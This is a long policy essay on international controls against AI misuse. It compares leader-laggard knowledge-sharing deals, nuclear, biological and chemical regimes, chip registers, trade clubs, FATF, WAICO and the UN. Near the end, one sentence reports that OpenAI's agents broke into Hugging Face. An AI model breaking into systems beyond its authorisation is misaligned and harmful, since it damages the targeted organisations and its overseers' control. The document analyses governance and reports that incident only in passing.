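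In the deal the paper examines, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, the leader hands over one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both permanently go back to what they would do without one, which usually means racing.

In one of the paper's examples, research succeeds in 40 per cent of rounds, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the transformative one. A leader working alone then needs 25 rounds on average to find it. The deal appeals to the laggard, which learns as fast as it would from its own research without paying for any, and gives up only its chance of winning.

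The leader's decision is harder. In the example, a piece of knowledge is worth 0.9 a round to a leader that has it alone, and 0.45 to each state once both have it. Withholding one piece gains the leader 0.45 in every later round, which adds up to 9 if a unit of payoff in the next round is worth 0.95 units now. But withholding also restarts the race, and the laggard's accidents then reduce the leader's payoff by an average of 0.25 a round, or just under 3 in total. A leader that was certain to win would stop sharing. But losing would leave it 5 worse off per round than winning, or 100 in total, so even a modest risk that the laggard will catch up can make the deal worthwhile.

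With these figures, the deal holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears only when the stakes are high. In a version where the penalty for losing is 1 a round instead of 4, the leader never shares, because it no longer fears the race enough. If ordinary advances in AI are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will give up anyway.

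They find the same pattern in the history of the NPT. The nuclear powers offered civil technology because several countries might soon have built a bomb, and most of the others accepted because they were not that close to building one.

The deal can hold even when monitoring is poor. In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule. The deal still holds in both versions for some parameter values, for example when transformative AI is so far off that the laggard's small chance of winning would not justify the cost of secret research.

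Payments can fail where sharing works. If the leader pays the laggard to stop and shares nothing, the gap keeps growing. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this will not agree to stop.

Access to a hosted model resembles a payment in this respect. A Chinese bank that used Claude would not learn how to build it, and the US government could cut the bank off within hours, as it did to foreign users in June 2026. Safety methods that Chinese companies could run themselves would be harder to withdraw. Chips fall in between, because a supplier can't easily take them back, but their owner will soon want newer ones.

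A deal on misuse would also require less of the laggard than the deal in the paper's model. China could continue its research as long as it did not publish its most dangerous models. It could still threaten to publish the next one, which would give the United States a reason to keep to the deal. The paper doesn't show whether the present gap is the right size, because nobody knows how many of its "discoveries" equal the four to seven months by which open models trail. Its model also has only two players, so it cannot account for a third country that publishes an equally capable model.

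### An atomic agency for AI

Belfield proposes two institutions that would divide the work as the IAEA and the NPT do. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check that countries and companies follow them, and help spread the benefits of AI, but it would not try to prevent the development of advanced models. The Secure Chips Agreement, which includes his chip register, would make exports depend on the agency's approval, much as the NPT forbids exports of nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards.

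His best argument concerns the number of suppliers. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If each supplier had a 2 per cent chance of defying the controls in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 70 per cent with 59 suppliers and about 6 per cent with three.

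Chips are also hard to stockpile, because each generation is out of date within months or years. A country that stops receiving them falls behind quickly, which makes the threat to withhold them effective. The controls would affect little else, because the chips in question make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

Critics of an IAEA for AI object that software is intangible, unlike uranium. Belfield accepts this for the finished model but not for its training, which requires expensive machines and a lot of electricity. Others doubt that governments agree enough about the danger. Belfield expects tests of advanced models to provide the evidence they lack. He also expects countries with strict rules to deny chips to any "compute haven" that tries to attract developers with lax ones, since it would threaten their security and undercut their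 companies.

Belfield admits that chip controls encourage smuggling, more efficient training and rival chip industries, and that countries may resent a system that divides them into haves and have-nots as the NPT did. A more serious weakness is that China would probably stay out, which Belfield attributes to its general antagonism with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. The nuclear system relied on the two main rivals enforcing it together. An agency of American allies would have no authority over the Chinese companies that publish most of the strongest open models, so it could prevent much less misuse than the comparison with the nuclear system might lead readers to expect.

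### Germs, chemicals and terrorists

Three other regimes are closer models for controls on AI misuse because they cover materials that a small group could turn into a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop or keep germs and toxins as weapons and requires them to stop anyone on their territory from doing so. Nearly 190 countries belong to it, but it has no inspectors. Members have promised to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks, but in many years fewer than half have done so. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the only complaint so far, against the United States in 2022, and failed to win enough votes.

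The Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, committed the worst known violation of it by secretly running a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

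Negotiators tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. According to Belfield, the American pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against inspections for fear of losing trade secrets. AI companies would have similar fears about inspectors who could see their model weights.

Australia convened the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly from ordinary imported chemicals. The group includes 42 countries and the European Union, but not China or Russia. Members align their export controls on chemicals, pathogens and laboratory equipment. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others, who agree not to make essentially the same sale without consulting it. This rule is meant to keep suppliers from undercutting each other, but it is not legally binding.

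Export lists also don't cover domestic purchases. Japan belonged to the Australia Group when the cult Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through front companies there, made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. A similar list for AI could name the abilities that members agree not to export. It could work for a model that a company sells to selected customers, but a company that publishes a model has no particular buyer to refuse.

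The closest precedent for misuse controls is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004 after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. It binds every country, including those that have not signed the weapons treaties. Governments must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also outlaw attempts to obtain them, secure dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports. The resolution did not require any government to give up its own weapons, which presumably made it easier for the five nuclear powers with vetoes to support.

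Almost every country has sent the UN Security Council's 1540 committee at least one report on its laws. The committee can help arrange assistance for countries that ask for it, but it cannot inspect or punish anyone. Many governments lack the money or trained officials to do what Resolution 1540 requires. In 2015, Islamic State used mustard gas that it had apparently made itself, on territory that neither the Iraqi nor the Syrian government controlled.

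Resolution 1540 is a weakest-link good, so its success depends on the country with the weakest controls, and a very large membership makes a gap more likely. If each of the 193 UN members had an independent 99 per cent chance of adequate controls, the chance of there being no gaps would be only about 14 per cent. Gaps would be less likely with controls on the strongest AI models, because only a few countries have companies that can build them. A similar resolution on AI could require those countries to test models before publication, and require the rest to outlaw the use of AI for attacks. The United States and China could each veto the resolution, but it would not have to restrict their own intelligence services.

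### What governments can count and what people can copy

Inspection has worked better for uranium than for pathogens, largely because the materials differ. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that having civil uses does not by itself make a technology impossible to control. In their account, the difficulty depends on how easily an inspector can tell military from civil use, and on how closely the technology is tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is also closely tied to other activities, they will see other secrets.

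The table compares the materials on these and related points.

| | Nuclear material | Pathogens and chemical precursors | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight, with some error | Precursors by weight; pathogens hardly, because they multiply | Yes, by serial number | They can count models but not copies |
| Can a holder copy it? | No | Pathogens with some skill; precursors need a chemical plant | No, only a very advanced factory can make more | Yes, perfectly and almost free |
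| Can outsiders detect it? | Often, from radiation and tiny traces | Rarely, because the laboratory looks like any other | Large data centres by their size and power use; single servers hardly | Not if someone keeps them on a private machine |
| Can governments separate it from civil use? | Largely | Poorly, since makers of vaccines and pesticides need many of the same things | Poorly | Poorly |
| Who owns it? | Mostly states and closely regulated companies | Universities, hospitals and companies | Mostly cloud companies and AI developers | Developers; after publication, anyone who downloads them |

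Chips come closest to nuclear material. They are physical objects that few factories can make, and a supplier can refuse to sell them. These features and the shared interest in excluding criminals make a supplier group for chips a reasonable idea. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper written with AI assistance, claims that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons in every respect that made agreement on them possible. Its main argument about verification is that development happens in software. That is true of weights, but the chips column gives a reason to doubt it for large training runs.

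Tracking chips reveals little about misuse, since a criminal needs only a few of them. Model weights are closer to the danger, but the nuclear analogy mostly fails for them because a stolen model, unlike stolen plutonium, can be copied and given to everybody. In this respect, published weights are more like a pathogen that has already spread.

Smallpox is a more encouraging precedent for guarding unpublished weights. After the disease was gone, countries destroyed their samples of the virus or gave them up, and since the 1980s only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have officially held any. The World Health Organization inspects both. Two rivals have therefore spent decades guarding something that anyone with a sample could copy. As with AI, however, secure storage prevents theft but does not stop somebody else from making the same thing. In a study published in 2018, Canadian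 researchers reconstructed horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail.

### Civil use, private owners and moving thresholds

Nuclear controls place little burden on civil users because most power reactors run on uranium containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, while weapons typically use uranium containing about 90 per cent. Inspectors can ban weapons-grade uranium from a power plant without affecting anybody's electricity. AI security work has no similar dividing line, because defenders and attackers need the same abilities. A government would therefore have to distinguish between users instead of materials, which customer checks on hosted models attempt to do.

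Private ownership does not rule out international inspection. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons entirely, regularly visit privately owned chemical plants, and much of the chemical industry supported that treaty. Companies do not always react this way, as the opposition of the pharmaceutical industry shows. Chemical companies had little to lose from a ban on weapons they did not want to make, whereas AI companies sell the models that inspectors would check.

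Moving thresholds are a bigger problem. A kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970. If the uranium needed for a bomb instead halved every year as designs improved, the IAEA's present threshold of 25 kilograms would fall below 1 kilogram within five years, and inspectors would soon be unable to tell a theft from a measurement error. Thresholds for chips and training runs fall in this way as AI developers become more efficient, so they would need frequent revision, which international bodies that decide by consensus rarely do well.

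The states in charge may also misuse the technology themselves. The NPT lets the five nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme while belonging to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. An AI treaty limited to non-state actors would similarly permit hacking by American and Chinese intelligence services. That would be hard to defend to Kenyan officials, who might have to give up open models while both powers kept spying on their ministries. In the 1960s, countries without nuclear weapons demanded civil nuclear technology in return for accepting such a bargain. Kenya could reasonably demand vetted access to the best defensive tools and help in using them.

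### How far a weak start is an excuse

Supporters of an AI regime reply that weapons controls also began with weak verification. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency adopted its model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. The Soviet Union long refused inspections on its territory, so the first big nuclear arms agreements relied on satellites and other intelligence that each side gathered itself. The IAEA now has 178 members and can inspect far more than its founders could have hoped. If governments had waited for good verification, they would have had no nuclear controls for decades.

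The reply is right that governments should not wait for perfect verification, but weak regimes do not always become strong. The Biological Weapons Convention also began without inspections, and half a century later it still has none. The IAEA improved partly because its methods suited nuclear material, and partly because the scandal over Iraq's hidden programme led members to accept stronger inspections. The Soviet anthrax scandal was at least as serious, yet it did not lead to inspections.

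Plutonium and chips also age differently. Plutonium that inspectors missed in 1965 was still there for them to find in 1975, and every new seal or camera helped to protect it. Chips wear out or go out of date, which may make them easier to control over time. A register that began with new chips would miss most of the existing ones at first. But if chips are useful for about five years, the register would cover most of the chips that matter by the end of that period, provided that all the major manufacturers took part.

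Governments can't catch up in this way once a model's weights are published, because nobody can recall them. The IAEA took thirteen years to write its model agreement, while open models have lately trailed the best private ones by only four to seven months. Governments that want to follow the nuclear example would therefore need to start by testing models before publication, even crudely, and could leave the slower work on chip inspections until later.

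## Trade clubs and organisations open to every state

The nuclear treaty rewarded countries for their restraint with civil technology. Members of a trade club instead agree to supply a public good and to penalise trade with countries that do not supply it.

### The price of staying out

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2015. Members of his climate club adopt a common carbon tax and charge a tariff on imports from non-members. Outsiders still benefit from the members' tax, because a stable climate is a public good. But tariff-free trade with the members is a club good, which a country can get only by joining. In Nordhaus's computer model, small tariffs were enough to hold together a large coalition that cut emissions deeply.

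By the same reasoning, a state joins a club that requires AI misuse controls only if it would lose more from being excluded than from complying. Suppose that a control costs a state 5 a year and prevents harm worth 2 to its own citizens. Complying leaves the state 3 worse off, so if it would lose 4 by being excluded, it joins, and the members never have to impose the penalty.

That assumes the state believes the threat. Exclusion also hurts the members, who lose a supplier or a customer. Suppose they lose 1 by excluding the state and gain 2 if it complies. They have reason to make the threat, but if the state refuses anyway, they lose 1 by carrying it out and gain nothing, except perhaps a reputation that makes the next country take their threats seriously. With a penalty of 4, the state joins only if it thinks the members are more than 75 per cent likely to carry out the threat. A penalty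 of 6 lowers that figure to 50 per cent, but harsher penalties usually hurt the members more, so the members are less likely to impose them.

Outsiders may also retaliate against the club's tariffs. Nordhaus assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to do so. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find such a promise hard to believe, because a country facing a tariff does best by imposing one in return. In their model with retaliation, nobody joins if free riding is worth more to a country than free trade with all the others. If free trade is worth more, the result is an assurance game, in which a country gains from joining only when more than half of the other countries join too.

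### Evidence that the threat works

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 600 students at two German universities, who played in groups of five for 25 rounds. In each round, players handed in one of two cards to show whether they would contribute to a public good or hold back. The instructions didn't mention trade or public goods. While a group kept trade separate from the public good, holding back always paid 3 more than contributing. If the group linked the two, players gained from trade only with others who had made the same choice. The table shows a player's payoff in the linked game.

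| How many of the other four contribute | Small gains from trade: contribute | Small gains: hold back | Large gains from trade: contribute | Large gains: hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 | 22 | 13 |

With large gains from trade, contributing pays once three others do it. With small gains, it pays only if all four do.

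The groups could vote four times on whether to link. In some groups, one vote in favour was enough. In others, linking needed three votes if the gains from trade were large and four if they were small, and everyone who voted for it then had to contribute. That rule guaranteed enough contributors for the remaining players to gain by joining them.

When the gains from trade were small and one vote was enough, all 20 groups tried linking, and about half failed to coordinate. In the first rounds after the vote, they earned slightly less on average (10.8 a round) than they had with the issues separate (11.3). Under the stricter rule, only 8 of 20 groups linked at the first opportunity, but 15 eventually did, and nearly all their members contributed. In the last five rounds, these groups earned 14 a round, compared with 10.2 for the five that kept the issues separate. Large gains from trade made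 the single-vote rule safer, and 15 of the 19 groups that tried linking under it succeeded.

Groups also recovered from only three of the 18 failures under the single-vote rule. This favours having an agreement take effect once enough countries have signed, rather than having a single government start it alone. The students all had identical payoffs and could count on free trade as long as they did not link the issues, but neither is true of the United States, China and Kenya.

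The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has both features that worked in the laboratory. It bans members from trading the restricted chemicals with non-members, and it took effect only after a minimum number of large consumers had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a study by Wagner (2015), which found that the trade ban made countries more likely to join as others did. Every country in the UN eventually joined, but the ban was only part of the reason. Chemical companies also found affordable substitutes, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch.

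Barrett and Dannenberg describe a similar success with oil tankers. Coastal states wanted to keep badly designed tankers out of their ports, so shipowners had to adopt the new design to stay in business. The threat to turn tankers away was believable because each state protected its own coast by carrying it out.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a closer parallel to controls on AI misuse, because it is meant to stop criminals. The G7 governments founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, including the United States and China. It sets standards, assesses how well countries meet them and publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Those on the "grey list" have promised to fix them. The much shorter blacklist includes North Korea and Iran.

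When the task force puts a country on its grey list, banks do most of the punishing, by checking customers from that country more closely or dropping them. The task force itself does not fine listed countries. Kida and Paetzold, writing for the International Monetary Fund in 2021, estimated that a grey listing reduces the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. Punishment by banks largely solves the problem of credibility, since banks act to protect themselves and no government has to decide to start a trade war.

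Listed countries usually pass the laws that the task force wants, but it is less certain whether those laws stop criminals. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and wrote to thousands of firms that set up companies for a fee. In almost half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries.

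The task force also lists mainly weak countries. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States their lowest grade for its rules on identifying who owns a company, but the task force did not list the country. It put Kenya on the grey list in 2024. A club for AI could easily end up getting countries like Kenya to pass the required laws while making exceptions for the countries that build the models.

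### Certifying a country's rules

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a club for AI in 2023. Their International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to supervise its AI developers to an agreed standard. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

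*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) compares such import restrictions to aviation, where states can keep out flights from countries that lack international certification. It also lists access to AI technology and computing power as possible rewards for joining.

Certifying countries lets each government inspect its own companies, so no foreigner needs to see their model weights. But somebody still has to decide which models the rules cover. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations in training, while other proposals for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25. The choice matters because DeepSeek V4-Pro is just under the European threshold but far above the one Trager and colleagues suggest.

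The certifier would also have to judge how well a country supervises its companies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries from S down to D, shows how this might look. For AI agents, the top grade requires rules, limits on permissions, human oversight, records of what an agent did and some regulatory action. Another part covers whether the country's accreditation body has joined an international arrangement for recognising certificates. The data for that part come from public searches, which can find a law more easily than evidence of whether anyone obeys it. *Global Shell Games* exposed the same weakness in money-laundering rules.

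Testing the models themselves would help only partly. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 warning that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. A certifier could confirm that a government had ordered the tests and acted on the results, but not that the models were harmless.

A club needs a larger penalty when its certifier makes mistakes. Suppose the certifier catches half of the states that only pretend to comply, and wrongly fails one honest state in ten. A state that complies then loses 3 plus a tenth of the penalty on average, while a state that pretends loses half of the penalty. Complying is the better choice only if the penalty is above 7.5, compared with 3 under a certifier that makes no mistakes. Better inspectors may therefore help a club more than higher tariffs, which also hurt its members.

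Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban. They can test a canister of refrigerant for banned chemicals, but they can't tell from a shirt whether the factory planned its shifts with GLM-5.3. A ban would work better on AI services sold over the internet, which are the focus of a February 2026 proposal. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose that democracies form a supply-chain coalition that admits AI agents to its markets only if they meet verifiable safety standards. They argue that export controls on computing power work only temporarily, because developers need less of it every year. Access to the world's largest markets should keep its value for longer.

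Their coalition would rely on cryptographic receipts, which prove which version of a model did a piece of work and keep a record that nobody can alter. A German hospital could then check that a foreign service had really used the certified model. Receipts protect honest customers from dishonest sellers, but they would not stop a ransomware gang, which needs no certificate because it doesn't sell services to hospitals. The coalition could act against misuse only by putting pressure on developers, who would lose honest customers if they did not meet the standard.

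One existing coalition, the American-led Pax Silica, cooperates on supply-chain security and economic advantage, according to the London think tank Chatham House. Some scholars, including Anton Leicht, think a coalition based on interests like these could become stronger than one based on shared values. Pax Silica could perhaps add safety conditions later, but its members joined for reasons other than safety, and a demanding standard might drive some away.

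### A club with or without China

In the earlier example, American safeguards alone reduced the ability available to attackers from 10 to 7, the level of the best Chinese model. If every other country except China then joined a club and imposed the same safeguards, attackers could still get 7. As long as Chinese companies build the second-best models and publish them, a club without China adds almost nothing to what the United States can achieve alone.

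The club could try to change what those companies do. Suppose a Chinese developer earns 4 from selling hosted services to customers in member countries, and would lose 3 by keeping its best model's weights private. The threat of losing those customers should be enough to stop it from publishing the weights. But European and American companies also run the published weights on their own machines, and many would object to losing them. China could compensate the developer or retaliate, as it did against American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. In that case the club again faces the assurance game, where many countries have to act together before any of them gains.

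Threatening to withhold chips would put less pressure on China to join a club than it might seem, because the United States already denies it the best ones. Washington could instead offer to lift some of the restrictions as a reward for joining, but it would have to believe that safer Chinese models were worth more than the advantage it gave up.

If China is a member, the difficulty is agreeing on a standard. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training methods, and that the United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. A standard that covered only public models and the publication of weights could avoid the first problem, because outsiders can check those for themselves. The money-laundering rules are encouraging because the United States and China both belong to the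 task force and accept a common standard against criminals.

Critics expect China to sign a treaty and then cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party excused Chinese ones. They want the United States and its allies to withhold chips, software and expertise from China instead, and think a well-run policy could preserve the advantage over China for close to ten years. Their objection is serious for limits on secret training runs but weaker for rules about public models, where cheating is visible. Withholding chips also does nothing about weights already on the internet.

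The club would more likely fail because neither the United States nor China would let it punish them. The task force decides by consensus, and a similar body for AI could discipline Malaysia but not either of those two. They would first have to agree on a standard and hold each other to it. A club could then help by spreading their standard to third countries before those countries' companies caught up, but it could not replace the agreement between the two.

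### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN

China has instead chosen an organisation that is open to any government and does not penalise those that stay out. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and the organisation is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Kenya and Malaysia also signed, but the United States and the members of the European Union did not. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

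The agreement establishing WAICO has the broad aim of keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which describes no inspections, certificates or penalties. When China proposed the organisation in 2025, a foreign ministry official said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. WAICO seems not to have issued any rule on misuse by the end of 2026.

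The most concrete offer made alongside WAICO is Xi Jinping's promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) adds that he wants to work with regional bodies such as the African Union. Split evenly among 130 developing countries, the offer provides about eight places a year for each. That could train a small government team in Nairobi, if the courses cover security and not just how to use Chinese products. Chinese state media also link WAICO to making AI itself an "international public good", by which they mean wider access to it.

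The UN's two bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, have wider membership and equally little power. Neither can bind a state or inspect a company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. The United States voted against the list of experts in February 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for governments and others, which the UN planned to hold first in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Chatham House finds that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI, and warns that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus tends to produce the weakest text everyone can accept.

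There are still good reasons to include every country. Attackers can rent servers, hide money and live almost anywhere, and only the local police can arrest them. Governments are also more likely to enforce rules they helped to write, and many need training and equipment before they can contribute anything. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for broad participation at the conference in Shanghai, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

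The opposing worry is that meetings will replace controls. Dodge and Hochberg call WAICO a structure in which Beijing sets the rules, though they note that the AI model Claude wrote most of that passage. But WAICO cannot bind its members, so Beijing can impose little through it. A greater danger is that China gets credit for leadership while its companies keep publishing capable models. China is the only frontier state in WAICO, so the organisation's meetings can do little about the strongest models that China could not do alone.

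Whether wide membership helps depends on the control. Limits on publishing model weights need only a few governments, and seeking agreement among all 193 in a universal organisation would only delay them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* acknowledges this trade-off between breadth and speed. Arresting criminals, repairing hospital software and testing models in Swahili need many governments, and a slow organisation that trains officials can still help with these.

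### Who should pay

Calling misuse control a global public good suggests that every country should contribute. Poorer countries can object that they did not build the models and earn little from them. A Kenyan official might fairly ask why Kenya should hire investigators because a company in California or Hangzhou released something dangerous. The label spreads responsibility from the few states that could reduce the danger at its source to the many that can only deal with the results. According to Chatham House, many of these countries care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it.

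A club can make this unfairness worse. In the first example, compliance costs the state 5 and saves it 2. Suppose its compliance is also worth 8 to other countries. A trade penalty of 4 would make the state comply, but it would bear a net loss of 3 so that others could gain 8. If the others instead paid it slightly more than 3, it would comply willingly and they would still be almost 5 better off.

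The Montreal Protocol used payments as well as penalties. Poorer countries got ten extra years to phase out the chemicals, and a fund that richer members set up in 1990 has since approved more than $4 billion to help with the cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for such help. The trade ban had been in the text since 1987, so the money probably influenced them more than the ban did.

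However, someone has to pay into the fund, and each donor would prefer that the others did. Technology can be cheaper to give than money. For example, Anthropic could let a Kenyan government team use one of its restricted models to scan the software used at the port of Mombasa. This access might be worth three times as much to Kenya as it costs the company, and it would help to fix the kind of weakness that criminals exploit. Hosted access is safer to give than civil nuclear technology because it is easier to withdraw. But after the suspension of Fable 5, Kenya might not want to depend on something that can be withdrawn so easily.

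Payments work less well between rivals, for the same reasons that a chip deal with China is difficult. They suit countries like Kenya, whose gain does not weaken the United States in its competition with China. Generosity might even help the United States compete, since China is already offering training.

### Whether states will act before a crisis

Chatham House doubts that any of this will happen soon. It argues that a durable system for governing AI may emerge only after a crisis, when inaction clearly does politicians more harm than cooperation. The United States and China put national advantage first, poorer countries want access, companies know more than the officials who regulate them, and governments disagree on the facts.

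In the joining condition, a crisis raises the gain a state expects from its own safety. A government that expected a control to save its country 2 might expect 6 after an AI-assisted attack on its hospitals. It would then adopt the control at a cost of 5, even without threats or payments from others.

The agreements of 2026 fit the argument fairly well. Countries founded WAICO without a crisis, and it has no power to enforce anything. The United States and China promised a channel for AI incidents two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that even a modest scare can get rivals to negotiate. But by late November the two governments had not publicly defined an incident. Either the scare was too small or a crisis produces announcements more easily than working arrangements. One year of agreements is too little evidence to tell which, and no durable system arose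 that year without a crisis.

A crisis is not always enough to make states cooperate, as the Soviet anthrax scandal showed. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception to the argument that they need one. Scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years before governments signed the treaty, but they had not yet proved what caused it, and hardly anyone had suffered visible harm.

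It also matters which organisations already exist when the crisis comes. After the attacks of September 2001, the Financial Action Task Force adopted standards against terrorist financing within about seven weeks, because it already had members, assessors and a way of putting pressure on countries. An AI body with a narrow job, such as comparing tests of published models, could be ready to expand in the same way. This potential to expand is a better argument for weak organisations than anything they have achieved so far, but it applies to WAICO and the UN dialogue only if they develop some technical ability before a crisis.

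Fear also fades, and if the government in the example lowers its estimate from 6 back to 2 after a few quiet years, it will want to leave. Countries that negotiate just after a crisis would therefore do well to include a trade penalty or a fund while everyone is still willing to sign, even though nobody needs either yet.
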